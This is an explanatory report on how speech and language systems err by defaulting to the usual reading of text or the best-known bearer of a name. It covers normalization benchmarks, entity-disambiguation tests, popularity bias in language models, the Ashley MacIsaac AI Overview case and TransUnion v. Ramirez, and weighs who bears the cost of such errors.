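| Ambiguous, 231 sentences | 68.8% | 55.4% | 94.4% |

Duplex was the best system on the general test and the worst on the ambiguous one. For example, it read "The train leaves on 1/4" as "the train leaves on one quarter". The researchers chose the 231 sentences for their difficulty, so the 55.4% figure doesn't measure how often Duplex fails in ordinary use. But the reversal shows that a general test can rank systems in the wrong order for cases where context matters.

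The hybrid still made mistakes. It could read "Henry III" as "Henry three" instead of "Henry the third", an error similar to the misread street. Bakhturina and colleagues note that the language model had learned from ordinary written text, in which people seldom spell out such names as they say them. So even a model that takes context into account can choose the wrong reading if it has rarely seen the right one written out.

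### GPT-4 against hand-written rules

In *A Chat About Boring Problems*, Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, a general-purpose language model not trained specifically for normalization. They gave it a set of worked examples, with at least two from each class, then sampled 20 answers for each sentence and took the most common one. The test set was again 7,551 sentences from the Wikipedia data, with Kestrel's output as the reference.

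After the researchers automatically filtered out harmless variations, GPT-4 still differed from the reference in 540 sentences. They checked those sentences by hand and found that GPT-4 was wrong in 108 and Kestrel in 174, which gives an accuracy of 98.6% for GPT-4 and 97.7% for Kestrel. Both figures may be slightly too high, because this check would have missed errors that both systems made in the same way.

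In one error, Kestrel read "9/11" in the phrase "student stories of 9/11" as "nine elevenths". GPT-4 gave "nine eleven", but an automatic comparison with the reference would have marked it wrong. A fraction may well be a sensible default for two numbers separated by a slash, but here the numbers referred to the September 11 terrorist attacks.

The researchers classed 64 of GPT-4's 108 errors as *format* errors, which keep the information but put it in a form that doesn't suit the context, such as a date of birth read digit by digit. GPT-4 also paraphrased, changing "originally mooted" to "originally suggested". It made 9 unrecoverable errors, including reading the code "cd 004913" as "c d four zero four nine one three". Kestrel made one, the "nine elevenths" misreading.

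Which system does less harm depends on how much worse an unrecoverable error is than an ordinary one. If an ordinary error counts as 1 and an unrecoverable error counts as k, GPT-4's total is 99 + 9k and Kestrel's is 173 + k. The totals are equal when k = 9.25, so Kestrel does less harm if an unrecoverable error is more than about nine times as bad as an ordinary one. It could easily be that much worse in a medical dose, but probably not in the title of a web page.

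This threshold is sensitive to a few judgments. *A Chat About Boring Problems* calls only three of GPT-4's nine errors egregious, because listeners could partly reconstruct the text in the others. Counting three serious errors for GPT-4 and one for Kestrel raises the threshold to 34. There are also so few unrecoverable errors that another sample of sentences could change their number considerably.

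### Number names and speech models in 2026

In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting*, Sproat (2022) challenged researchers to eliminate unrecoverable errors using neural networks alone. He argued that more data would not be enough, because even thousands of examples had failed to teach networks to read numbers with complete reliability. People learn number names from far fewer examples by memorising the basic words, practising counting, and learning rules for building the rest.

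Four years later, Li and Sproat (2026) reported in *Last Words* that number naming was practically solved. They invented six languages with different rules for building number names, so that the answers could not have been in any model's training data. One language puts the units before the tens, as German does, and another uses "thousand two" for 2,000 but "one thousand" for 1,000. They gave each model about 50 examples per language and asked for the names of 500 other numbers below a million.

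Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages. Its apparent errors in the other two came from a mistake in the reference, as with "nine elevenths". The researchers' grammar had a bug that applied a special rule for "one" to every multiplier beginning with the digit 1, such as 163. Opus had inferred the sensible rule, so Li and Sproat counted its performance as perfect.

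Speech systems did much worse on a broader test in July 2026. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six speech models on 1,375 difficult Chinese and English cases. A speech recogniser transcribed the audio, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the transcript matched any reading on a human-written list. Their own model had the best overall score in English, 65.7%, which means it misread about a third of the cases. Even so, it ranked first on a public leaderboard where listeners compare voices without knowing which system produced them, though its lead was within the margin of error.

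| Kind of text, English | Best score of any model |
|---|---|
| Money and finance | 82.8% |
| Numbers, dates and times | 78.7% |
| Abbreviations and acronyms | 63.3% |
| Codes and addresses | 61.5% |
| Formulas, units and symbols | 45.1% |

The two results don't conflict, because they concern different tasks and different models. In the invented languages, every number had one correct name, and a model that worked out the rules could get them all right. The speech benchmark includes "VII", "CRISPR", email addresses and equations, where a system also has to recognise what kind of thing it is reading. Opus 4.8 is a frontier language model that writes text, while the benchmark tested models that turn written text into sound. Most of the rival models have only 1.5 to 3.5 billion parameters. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues warned in 2019 that systems of this sort would make embarrassing errors that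 are hard to fix, because there is no written output for a grammar to constrain.

Developers can have a language model write the text out in words before the voice reads it, but this adds delay and can introduce mistakes. *Ready to Speak* (2026) tested the approach on answers that a language model had written to be read aloud. A separate normalization step made them much more suitable for speech but doubled the processing time, which matters in a conversation. *TontaubeV1* (2026) describes a speech system with an optional normalizer and warns that the normalizer may change the wording. In *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini spelled out abbreviations that people say as words.

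Commercial text-to-speech products still use the usual reading in contexts where it is wrong. In *CN-NewsTTS Bench*, Luo (2026) sent Chinese news sentences to seven speech products in June 2026, without pronunciation hints. The best product read 87.9% of the targets correctly, and the worst 24.4%. Four of the seven, including those from Google and Amazon, got none of the 224 sports scores right. Their most common mistake was to read the hyphen in a score such as "96-91" as a range, "ninety-six to ninety-one", which is the right reading in many other sentences.

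Luo generated the sentences from a few templates, so the 224 failures probably come from one default applied every time. The best product read 99.6% of the scores correctly, so the sentences contained the information needed.

Languages with less training data probably have more of these problems. *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech* (2026) found that numbers and dates were the hardest kind of text for the systems it tested. But some of the measured errors came from the speech recogniser used for scoring, not from the systems themselves.

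### What "unrecoverable" leaves out

The distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable errors works well when the harm comes from false information, such as a wrong price, dose or distance. A driver who hears "forty five kilometer" still understands the distance, but one who hears the wrong house number may go to the wrong house.

"Malcolm Ten" doesn't fit it. A driver can compare the spoken name with the street sign, and Bland immediately knew which street it was. The misreading also preserves the written symbol, since X is a normal way to write ten. In the scheme of *A Chat About Boring Problems* it would probably count as a format error, the only category that by definition contains no unrecoverable errors. That would place it among the mildest mistakes on the scale, although a listener who recovers the name may still be insulted by the misreading.

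Listeners may even need to recover the name to be insulted. A listener who has never heard of Malcolm X might lose a minute looking for a street called Malcolm Ten, but would have no reason to take offence. The people most likely to be hurt know the name well, so they can also most easily work out what the text said. For this kind of harm, how easily listeners can recover the text is a poor guide to how bad the error is.

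"Nine elevenths" is also hard to place on the scale. The researchers labelled it unrecoverable, but many listeners who heard "student stories of nine elevenths" would realise that the text said 9/11. Because the scale measures only lost information, the error would get the same rating for a student in a hurry, who might find it funny, as for someone who lost a parent in the attacks, who might not.

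## Why do systems link a name to its best-known bearer?

A name can have several bearers, just as "9/11" can have several readings. *Entity disambiguation* means deciding which person, place or thing a name refers to in a given text. Search engines do this when someone looks up a person with a common name, and lenders do it when they match names to credit files. Programs for the task typically combine how often the name refers to each bearer overall with how well each bearer fits the surrounding words.

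### Combining a base rate with context

*Robustness Evaluation of Entity Disambiguation Using Prior Probes* (Provatorova, Vakulenko and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of the name Michael Jordan, which may refer to the basketball player or to a scientist known for work on machine learning. The player has the higher base rate, which researchers in this field call the prior.

Suppose a collection of articles mentions Michael Jordan 1,000 times, with 980 mentions of the player and 20 of the scientist. If the words "machine learning" appear near half of the mentions of the scientist but only one in 1,000 of those of the player, then about 10 mentions of the scientist and one of the player have those words nearby. A program that finds "machine learning" near the name should pick the scientist, because there is about a 91% chance that the name refers to him.

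A weaker clue should not change the answer. If "California" appears in 30% of the passages about the scientist and 3% of those about the player, the word is ten times as common in passages about the scientist, but the player is still the better guess.

| Invented example, 1,000 mentions | Player | Scientist | Probability of the scientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mentions | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| "Machine learning" nearby | about 1 | 10 | 91% |
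| "California" nearby | about 29 | 6 | 17% |

The general rule multiplies the odds before reading the text by a factor for the words in it:

odds of scientist to player = (20 / 980) × P(words | scientist) / P(words | player)

The factor for "machine learning" is 0.5 / 0.001 = 500, which outweighs odds of 49 to 1 against the scientist. The factor for "California" is only 10.

A program can pick the wrong person by giving the context too little weight. Suppose it raises the factor to a power w, where 1 is the correct weight and 0 means ignoring the text. With w at 0.5, the factor of 500 shrinks to about 22, which is less than 49, so the program picks the player. It needs a w of at least 0.63 to pick the scientist, but 0.36 would be enough if the player were only nine times as common. Underweighting the context therefore causes more mistakes about people whose namesakes are far more famous than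 they are.

Like the rule that read every X as a numeral, a program that always picked the player would do well on an ordinary test, scoring 98%. Researchers built many of the standard tests from news articles and tweets, which mostly mention famous entities. According to Provatorova and colleagues, Guo and Barbosa showed in 2018 that a program that learned only base rates did about as well on such tests as the best systems of the time.

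### A test of overshadowed names

An *overshadowed entity* shares its name with a better-known one. It can still be well known itself, as the scientist Michael Jordan is among researchers, and an obscure entity with a unique name is not overshadowed. Provatorova and colleagues gave three disambiguation systems a text that was clearly about the scientist, but the systems still ranked the basketball player higher. Adding context did not help, even when a system had correctly identified "machine learning" as a topic of the text.

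To measure the problem, they built a test called ShadowLink from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the subjects that share a name. They measured how well known each subject was by counting the links to its article from other Wikipedia articles. They took the test passages from outside web pages that the articles cite, because many systems had trained on Wikipedia itself. They searched these pages for a subject's full name, so that they knew who or what the passage was about, and then replaced the full name with the shared one. For example, they changed "Paul Smith" to "Smith".

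The test covers 904 shared names, each with a best-known bearer and at least one overshadowed bearer. The passages average about 29 words. A control group contains 904 rare entities, most with unambiguous names. None of the rare entities has more than 56 incoming links, the median for the overshadowed entities, so each is at least as obscure as a typical overshadowed entity.

Provatorova and colleagues tested eight systems and reported F-scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all mentions it links correctly. If a system always answers, its F-score equals its accuracy. Five of the systems scored as follows.

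| System | Overshadowed | Best-known bearer | Rare, mostly unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| TagMe 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| WAT | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| GENRE | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| REL | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.91 |

The best score on overshadowed entities, the less common bearers of an ambiguous name, was 0.35. GENRE scored 0.26 on them but 0.93 on the control group, so rarity alone did not cause the low score. Ambiguity lowered scores even for the best-known bearers, on which GENRE scored 0.42, but the systems did worst on the less common ones.

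People found the same passages much easier. Two annotators each read 91 of them and either chose between the best-known bearer and an overshadowed one or marked the passage as ambiguous. After the researchers removed the 14 passages that at least one annotator had marked, the annotators averaged 0.96 on overshadowed entities and 0.95 on the best-known ones, so fame made almost no difference. The annotators had an easier task than the systems, which could pick any entity and had to deal with the ambiguous passages too, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.96 and 0.35.

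### What systems answer when the text gives no clue

To find out whether base rates caused the systems' errors, Provatorova and colleagues put each name into seven sentences that contained no useful information, such as "This reminded me of Smith today." They treated a system's answer to such a sentence as its default for that name, then checked whether it gave the same answer when the passage contained clues.

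| Answers about overshadowed entities | AIDA | WAT | GENRE | REL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33% | 25% | 26% | 21% |
| Wrong, same as the default | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| Wrong, different from the default | 39% | 16% | 30% | 28% |
| No entity given | 8% | 28% | 0% | 1% |

Provatorova and colleagues conclude that most errors on overshadowed entities come from the systems' defaults. This is true of WAT, GENRE and REL, whose defaults account for 59% to 67% of their wrong answers. In AIDA, the best of the four, the default accounts for only about a third. AIDA responded to the context more often but frequently chose another wrong entity. Making a system more sensitive to context may therefore replace one kind of mistake with another, unless the system also uses the context well.

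WAT was less confident on the uninformative sentences, so a developer could use its confidence scores to find names that the text leaves ambiguous. REL's and GENRE's scores were not useful for this.

### Finding the right document

A program that answers questions by searching a large collection of documents can retrieve a document about the wrong bearer of a name. Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, give the example "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" The question is about a musician of that name, who plays the trombone. A retrieval program called BLINK ranked the president's Wikipedia article first, followed by the article on his assassin, John Wilkes Booth. The musician's article came sixth.

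A program that always took "Abe Lincoln" to mean the president would get every question about the president right, so Chen and colleagues built groups of questions, called AmbER sets, that cover both the most popular bearer of a name and less popular ones. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views in October 2019. Each question had to contain enough information to identify its subject. A question about a musical instrument qualifies, but "Where was Abe Lincoln born?" does not, because everyone with that name has a birthplace.

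The researchers generated about 80,000 queries automatically from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. One collection covers people, including a judo competitor called Yoko Ono, and the other covers things such as films, songs and companies. The queries include questions, claims to check, and requests for a particular fact. Every retrieval program did worse on the less popular bearers of a name, in both collections and all three formats.

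| Program | Right article first: most popular | Right article first: less popular | Wrong namesake ranked higher: most popular | Wrong namesake ranked higher: less popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

TF-IDF matches words, DPR compares numerical representations of the texts, and BLINK and Bootleg identify the entities in a question and use them to rank documents. Bootleg did best, but it was almost eight times as likely to rank the wrong namesake above the right one when the question was about a less popular person. The difference in its accuracy was much smaller, 77% for more popular people and 59% for less popular ones, because accuracy also counts failures unrelated to namesakes. Bootleg found the right article for every question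 in only 36% of the sets.

### Language models and shortlists

By 2026, large language models had greatly improved results on overshadowed names. *Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) splits the task into two steps. A retrieval program first produces a shortlist of 16 candidates with short descriptions. A language model then reads the passage and picks a candidate, or answers "None of the candidates". The models received no training for the task in the main experiments.

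The researchers compared three ways of making the shortlist. They used Wikipedia's search function, BM25 (a standard keyword-matching method) on a curated list of entities, and VERBALIZED, a neural network trained for entity disambiguation. VERBALIZED can also choose an entity by itself. The next table gives F-scores out of 100 on ShadowLink, with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, choosing from each shortlist.

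| Method | Right entity on shortlist, overshadowed names | Score, overshadowed | Score, best-known bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERBALIZED alone | no shortlist | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Wikipedia search, then GPT-5.4-mini | 82.5% | 59.7 | 79.6 |
| BM25, then GPT-5.4-mini | 84.0% | 74.8 | 86.8 |
| VERBALIZED, then GPT-5.4-mini | 95.4% | 83.8 | 84.8 |

The open model Qwen3-32B, using VERBALIZED's shortlist, had the highest score on overshadowed entities, 84.0. Nearly every combination scored about 98 on rare entities with distinctive names. The best score in 2021 was equivalent to 35. That comparison is only approximate because the test setups differ, but the improvement is too large to be explained by the different setups.

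There may also be little room left for improvement on this test. About 15% of the passages in the 2021 human check were ambiguous. If readers got 96% of the clear passages right and guessed between two bearers in the rest, they would score about 89%. The language models' scores may be inflated, though, because the passages come from public web pages that could be in their training data.

A capable model can still fall back on the usual answer if another part of the system supplies poor alternatives. With VERBALIZED's shortlist, GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well on overshadowed entities as on the best-known ones. With Wikipedia search, it scored 20 points lower on them, partly because the right entity was more often missing from the shortlist. But the model did 15 points better with BM25 than with Wikipedia search, even though both included the right entity about equally often, so missing entities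 can't be the only reason. Polat and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia search returned less informative candidates, including disambiguation pages.

GPT-5.4-mini sometimes failed even when the right candidate was on the shortlist. Polat and colleagues examined 30 news examples in which the three shortlists led to different answers. In several, "England" referred to the national football team and the text clearly described a match, but the model chose the country. The researchers attribute this error to a preference for the dominant meaning. The examples can't show how common the error is, because the researchers looked only at cases where the answers differed.

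Answering "None of the candidates" is a simple form of abstention. When Polat and colleagues counted correct abstentions as successes, the average score for BM25 and GPT-5.4-mini across nine test sets rose from 86.3 to 90.7, although the model's answers were the same. The right entity was missing from 9.6% of the shortlists, and the model abstained in about 45% of those cases. These correct abstentions made up about 4.3% of all cases, which accounts for nearly all of the 4.4-point gain.

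When the right entity was missing from the list, the model named a wrong one more than half the time. About a quarter of its abstentions were unnecessary, because the right entity was on the list. Such mistakes matter far more in a summary of criminal convictions than in the links of an encyclopedia.

### Popular wrong answers

Fame can also affect a choice between entities with different names, as it did when language models compared the lengths of rivers. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026). They changed only the three wrong options in each question. GPT-4o generated 20 wrong answers per question, and the researchers selected from these according to Wikipedia page views.

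The PopMCQ test has six versions of each question. The baseline uses random wrong options. In the "popular trap", all three wrong options are more popular than the right answer, and in the "reverse control", all three are less popular. On one question, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less popular Marie de' Medici.

Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.89 in the popular trap between whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite was right and how popular its chosen option was. The trap's design largely produces this correlation, because the right answer is always the least popular of the four options, so every mistake is a choice of something more popular. A model that picked at random would also show a strong negative correlation. Changes in accuracy are better evidence, because the design does not force a model to make more mistakes when the wrong options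 are famous.

| Accuracy on 874 questions | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, were 6.4 and 7.4 percentage points less accurate in the trap. OpenAI's o1-mini, an earlier model trained to reason before answering, fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. With 874 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all three drops. Claude and Gemini also did slightly better than the baseline when the right answer was the most popular option, as expected if they favor popular answers.

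In the trap, the four smaller models either improved or barely changed. Abdallah and colleagues explain that a famous but irrelevant option can be easier to rule out than a random one that fits the question. This also complicates the result for the larger models, because replacing the wrong options changes more than their popularity. However, the researchers found that popularity was only weakly related to GPT-4o's plausibility ratings for the options.

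DeepSeek-V2-Lite's accuracy stayed the same, but it picked one of the two most popular options more often in trap questions (66%) than in baseline questions (50%). Popularity seems to have influenced which wrong answer it gave.

Abdallah and colleagues also tested whether models chose wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. They had five models answer without any options, then looked at the trap results for the questions each model had answered correctly. The models got only 52% of these right when they had to choose from the list. A comparison with the same questions in the baseline is needed to tell whether popular options drew the models away from facts they knew. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.5% on the trap versions of questions it had answered correctly without options and 33.6% on all trap questions, so it may simply have had trouble with the multiple-choice format.

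Another version of the test made "None of the above" the right answer. Across all models, they chose it only 11% of the time and chose the most popular entity 34% of the time. Results varied widely, with Qwen2.5-7B answering correctly 3.2% of the time and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 68.6%. Abdallah and colleagues interpreted the overall pattern as a failure to express uncertainty.

A proposed correction called PopDebias assumes that a model's probability for an option is proportional to a popularity factor multiplied by a belief that does not depend on popularity. Dividing the probability by an estimate of that factor should then recover the belief. The method raised accuracy by up to 54.1 percentage points when popularity pressure was strong. But a rule that always chose the least popular option would score 100% in the popular trap, so large gains there are weak evidence that the method helps on ordinary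 questions.

Base rates are also informative. In the invented Michael Jordan example, a program that ignored them would pick the scientist whenever "California" appeared nearby, and would be wrong about 29 times out of 35. Abdallah and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating how strongly popularity has affected the model on each question. A useful correction has to weight the base rate according to how often each person or thing will come up in actual use.

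### The Ashley MacIsaac case

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was due to play a concert on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. According to iNFOnews' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*, the First Nation confronted him with a false AI Overview, the AI-generated summary that Google often places above its search results, and cancelled the concert because of it. MacIsaac said the summary falsely listed him as being on the national sex offender registry and as having convictions for sexual assault and internet luring, among other offences.

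The First Nation apologised, and Google changed the results. MacIsaac told reporters that he feared for his safety and wondered whether an earlier cancellation in Mexico had the same cause. In Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, he said he felt afraid on stage a few days after learning of the summary.

MacIsaac filed a claim for $1.5 million with the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. He argued that Google was liable for the "defective design" of the AI Overview and should have known that the feature could return false information. He ended the case through a notice of discontinuance on 29 July, according to Ridder's (2026) Canadian Press report, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. The notice gave no reason, and no court tested the claims.

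Several reports cite MacIsaac himself for the explanation that Google had confused him with another man. *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (The Globe and Mail, 2025) provides stronger support because it states as fact that the summary blended the two men's biographies. It says the other man "appears to be" a resident of Newfoundland and Labrador with the same last name. It also describes a later search for MacIsaac's name and a town connected to the other man, which returned a summary saying that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault.

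Google's spokesperson was less specific, saying that the company uses examples to improve its systems when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". Unpublished's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) reproduces a National Post report that by May, searching for the Newfoundland man's offences brought up a warning that those offences had been wrongly linked to MacIsaac. The warning was also an AI Overview and may have drawn on news coverage of the dispute, so it was not an admission by Google. Journalists have documented the confusion with a namesake, but neither Google nor a court has confirmed it.

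The technical cause is less certain. News stories usually give a person's full name once and then only the surname. A program that linked "MacIsaac" to the best-known MacIsaac in Atlantic Canada would be giving the usual answer, but in this rare context it would attribute the other man's crimes to the fiddler. Or the search may have retrieved pages about both men, and the language model may have merged them regardless of which man was better known. The search that included the town fits this second explanation at least as well, because it combined the fiddler's full name with a detail about the other man.

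## What makes an error socially costly, and who bears the cost?

Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a false summary, and strangers who read it may have taken him for a sex offender. The lost concert is a *material harm*, a loss of money, work, health, liberty or opportunity. The strangers' belief is a *harm to reputation*, which means that other people think worse of someone. An error can also insult people by treating them as less important than they are, or erase them by treating them as if they didn't exist. Allison Bland reported no material harm from "Malcolm Ten", and nobody thought less of her or of Malcolm X because of it. She complained because the misreading implied to her that no Black engineers worked at Google Maps.

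Material harm depends on what somebody does with the wrong output, while reputational harm depends on whether other people see and believe it. A false statement can insult someone even if nobody acts on it, nobody else hears it, and that person knows it is false.

### TransUnion v. Ramirez

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals with whom American businesses generally may not deal. Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021) recounts that TransUnion, one of the three large American credit reporting agencies, began selling a product called OFAC Name Screen Alert shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

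According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), when a business ordered a credit check, TransUnion's software compared the consumer's first and last names with those on the list. If both matched, TransUnion placed an alert on the credit report calling the consumer a "potential match". The software compared no other data, even though thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with somebody on the list.

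Sergio Ramirez was one of them. According to JD Supra, a car salesman refused to sell to him because of the alert. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) adds that the alert embarrassed him in front of his family and led him to cancel a holiday.

Matching on names alone protected businesses from missing somebody on the list, but consumers bore most of the cost of the false matches. An example with invented numbers shows why a business might still want the product. Suppose only one in 1,000 alerts is correct, and doing business with that person would cost a business 100,000 units in penalties. Each false alert costs the business 50 units in lost sales and the consumer 500.

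| Invented example, 1,000 matching names | Cost to businesses | Cost to consumers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Alerts on every match | 49,950 | 499,500 | 549,450 |

The alerts halve the cost to businesses but make the total cost more than five times as large. A missed match can also harm the public, and if that harm exceeded about 450,000 units, the alerts would be worth having. But TransUnion could have kept searching for real matches and removed many false ones by also comparing dates of birth. A business that bears at most a tenth of the cost has little reason to pay for that improvement.

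Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files, arguing that TransUnion had failed to use reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. TransUnion had sent businesses reports containing the alerts for 1,853 of them, but not for the other 6,332. The Court ruled 5–4 that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm and could seek damages over the alerts in federal court. The majority compared an alert that no business had seen to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, and SCOTUSblog quotes his objection that Congress had judged such misdeeds to "deserve redress".

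The same matching rule produced all 8,185 alerts, and an accuracy test would count every false one equally. But in the majority's view, fewer than a quarter of the alerts caused harm that a federal court could compensate. So the harm an error causes can depend on events after the prediction, which the predictive system may have no record of.

### Errors that fall on the same people

Expected cost calculations usually treat every mistake of one kind as equally harmful. This works badly if the tenth such mistake a person experiences hurts them more than the first.

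In 1995 the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner at the Cosmos Club, a private club in Washington, on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. He had been the club's first Black member. Ayee (2015), in *ABC's of John Hope Franklin*, recounts that a white woman handed him her coat check and demanded that he fetch her coat. Franklin politely replied that the club's attendants all wore uniforms and that one of them would be happy to help.

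Taken alone, the mistake was a brief indignity for Franklin. But he later described it as an example of how entrenched racist stereotypes remained, and other Black Americans have had similar experiences. *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (Gardiner, 2018) quotes Barack Obama's remark that every Black professional man of his age has been handed car keys while waiting for his car outside a restaurant.

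The philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* (2020) that when many people use a visible trait such as race to guess somebody's status, the same person risks being misjudged in many places and for most of a lifetime. Frequent mistakes deprive people of chances to show authority, which makes them less likely to advance. People may also take burdensome steps to avoid being misjudged, or live in fear of it, even on days when nobody misjudges them.

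Errors can do more total harm when they fall repeatedly on the same people, even if accuracy is unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wrong guess about a person's job does 1 unit of harm, and that a person who suffers ten in a year also starts avoiding the places where it happens, which does another 100 units. If 1,000 wrong guesses fall at random on 10,000 people in a year, almost nobody suffers ten, and the total harm is about 1,000 units. If they all fall on the same 100 people, ten each, the total is 100 × (10 + 100) = 11,000 units.

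Bolinger applies the same reasoning to a well-known legal puzzle. A bus injures a pedestrian in a town where the Blue Bus Company runs 90% of the buses. A court that held the company liable on that basis alone would be right about nine times in ten. But if the court did this in every case that lacked better evidence, the Blue Bus Company would have to pay damages even for the accidents its competitor caused. Relying on eyewitnesses who are right only 80% of the time would lead to more mistakes, but they wouldn't all fall on one company.

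A program that always gives the usual answer behaves like that court. All of its mistakes fall on the people in rare contexts.

Bolinger compares people who cause harm together by making the same assumption to the torturers in a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Each of a thousand torturers presses a button that adds an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, and together they cause agony. Bolinger concludes that people have a stronger moral reason not to make the assumption if they know that many others make it. A single software product can cause this kind of cumulative harm, because it may respond to millions of people.

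### Two readings of "Malcolm Ten"

Benjamin sees the misread street as part of such a pattern. She calls it "more than a glitch" and describes it as a form of exclusion that results from how the technology industry sets priorities and defines solutions. She argues that programmers come from a narrow racial, gender and class demographic, and that their norms become part of software that everyone else uses for directions. She compares the result to gentrification, in which newcomers displace a neighborhood's residents. Her argument doesn't require that any programmer meant harm. She thinks that glitches, which most people see as brief interruptions of an otherwise sound system, can be evidence of how the system normally works.

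The rival reading is that a useful general rule failed on an unusual string, as general rules do. On this view, "Malcolm Ten" has the same explanation as "Oak Doctor" would, and its connection with race is a coincidence. *Discriminatory data* acknowledges that one could see the error as random, but takes Bland's point to be that a Black person would have recognised and corrected it.

In both readings, the software mistook X for a numeral, so inspecting the code would not show which is right. They differ on why nobody caught the mistake before drivers heard it, and several kinds of evidence would be relevant to that question.

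In one test, researchers could compare how often the voice misreads names that matter to Black communities and names that matter to other groups. If the error rates were equal for names that drivers hear equally often, the ordinary explanation would gain support. Matching the names by how often they appear in the training text would be a worse test. Benjamin could reply that some names are rare in that text partly because Black history has been neglected, so the comparison would remove part of the effect it was meant to measure.

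A smaller check would be to have the voice read Avenue X, which is also in Brooklyn. If it read that name correctly, the software could already treat X as a letter in a street name, and the failure on Malcolm X Boulevard would need a further explanation. However, "Avenue" is a much clearer clue than "Malcolm" that the X is a letter.

The company's records would be more informative, because they could show which street names developers tested before release and whether the developers took longer to correct this error than similar errors that other groups reported. Bland's inference that Google Maps had no Black engineers could be false even if Benjamin is right about priorities. A team with several Black engineers could still miss the error if none of them worked on Roman numerals or tested that street.

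One street name isn't enough to make these comparisons, so the anecdote fits both readings. Which reading is right matters more for fixing the error than for judging its harm, because a listener may feel insulted either way. A new dictionary entry would fix an isolated accident, but if the error came from what developers chose to test, there are probably similar errors that nobody has reported.

### How much evidence is enough

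A developer has to decide how strong the evidence that X is a surname must be before the voice reads it as a letter. Philosophers of science have long debated whether facts alone can settle such questions. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers of the mid-twentieth century tried to keep values out of one part of science, judging whether evidence supports a hypothesis.

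Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so scientists who accept or reject one must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that this decision depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence.

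Anyone testing for rare errors has to choose how much confidence to require. Ruling out an error rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence takes 299 error-free examples, and doing so with 99% confidence takes 459. Choosing between these levels requires a judgment about how bad it would be to approve a faulty system.

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. One of her examples is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists disagreed about how to classify borderline slides of rat liver. Calling a borderline slide cancerous raises the chance that regulators will restrict a harmless chemical, while calling it healthy raises the chance that they will permit a dangerous one. People who label training data face similar choices. A labeller who marks every doubtful X as a numeral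 has in effect decided which mistake the system should make, perhaps without considering the harm it could cause.

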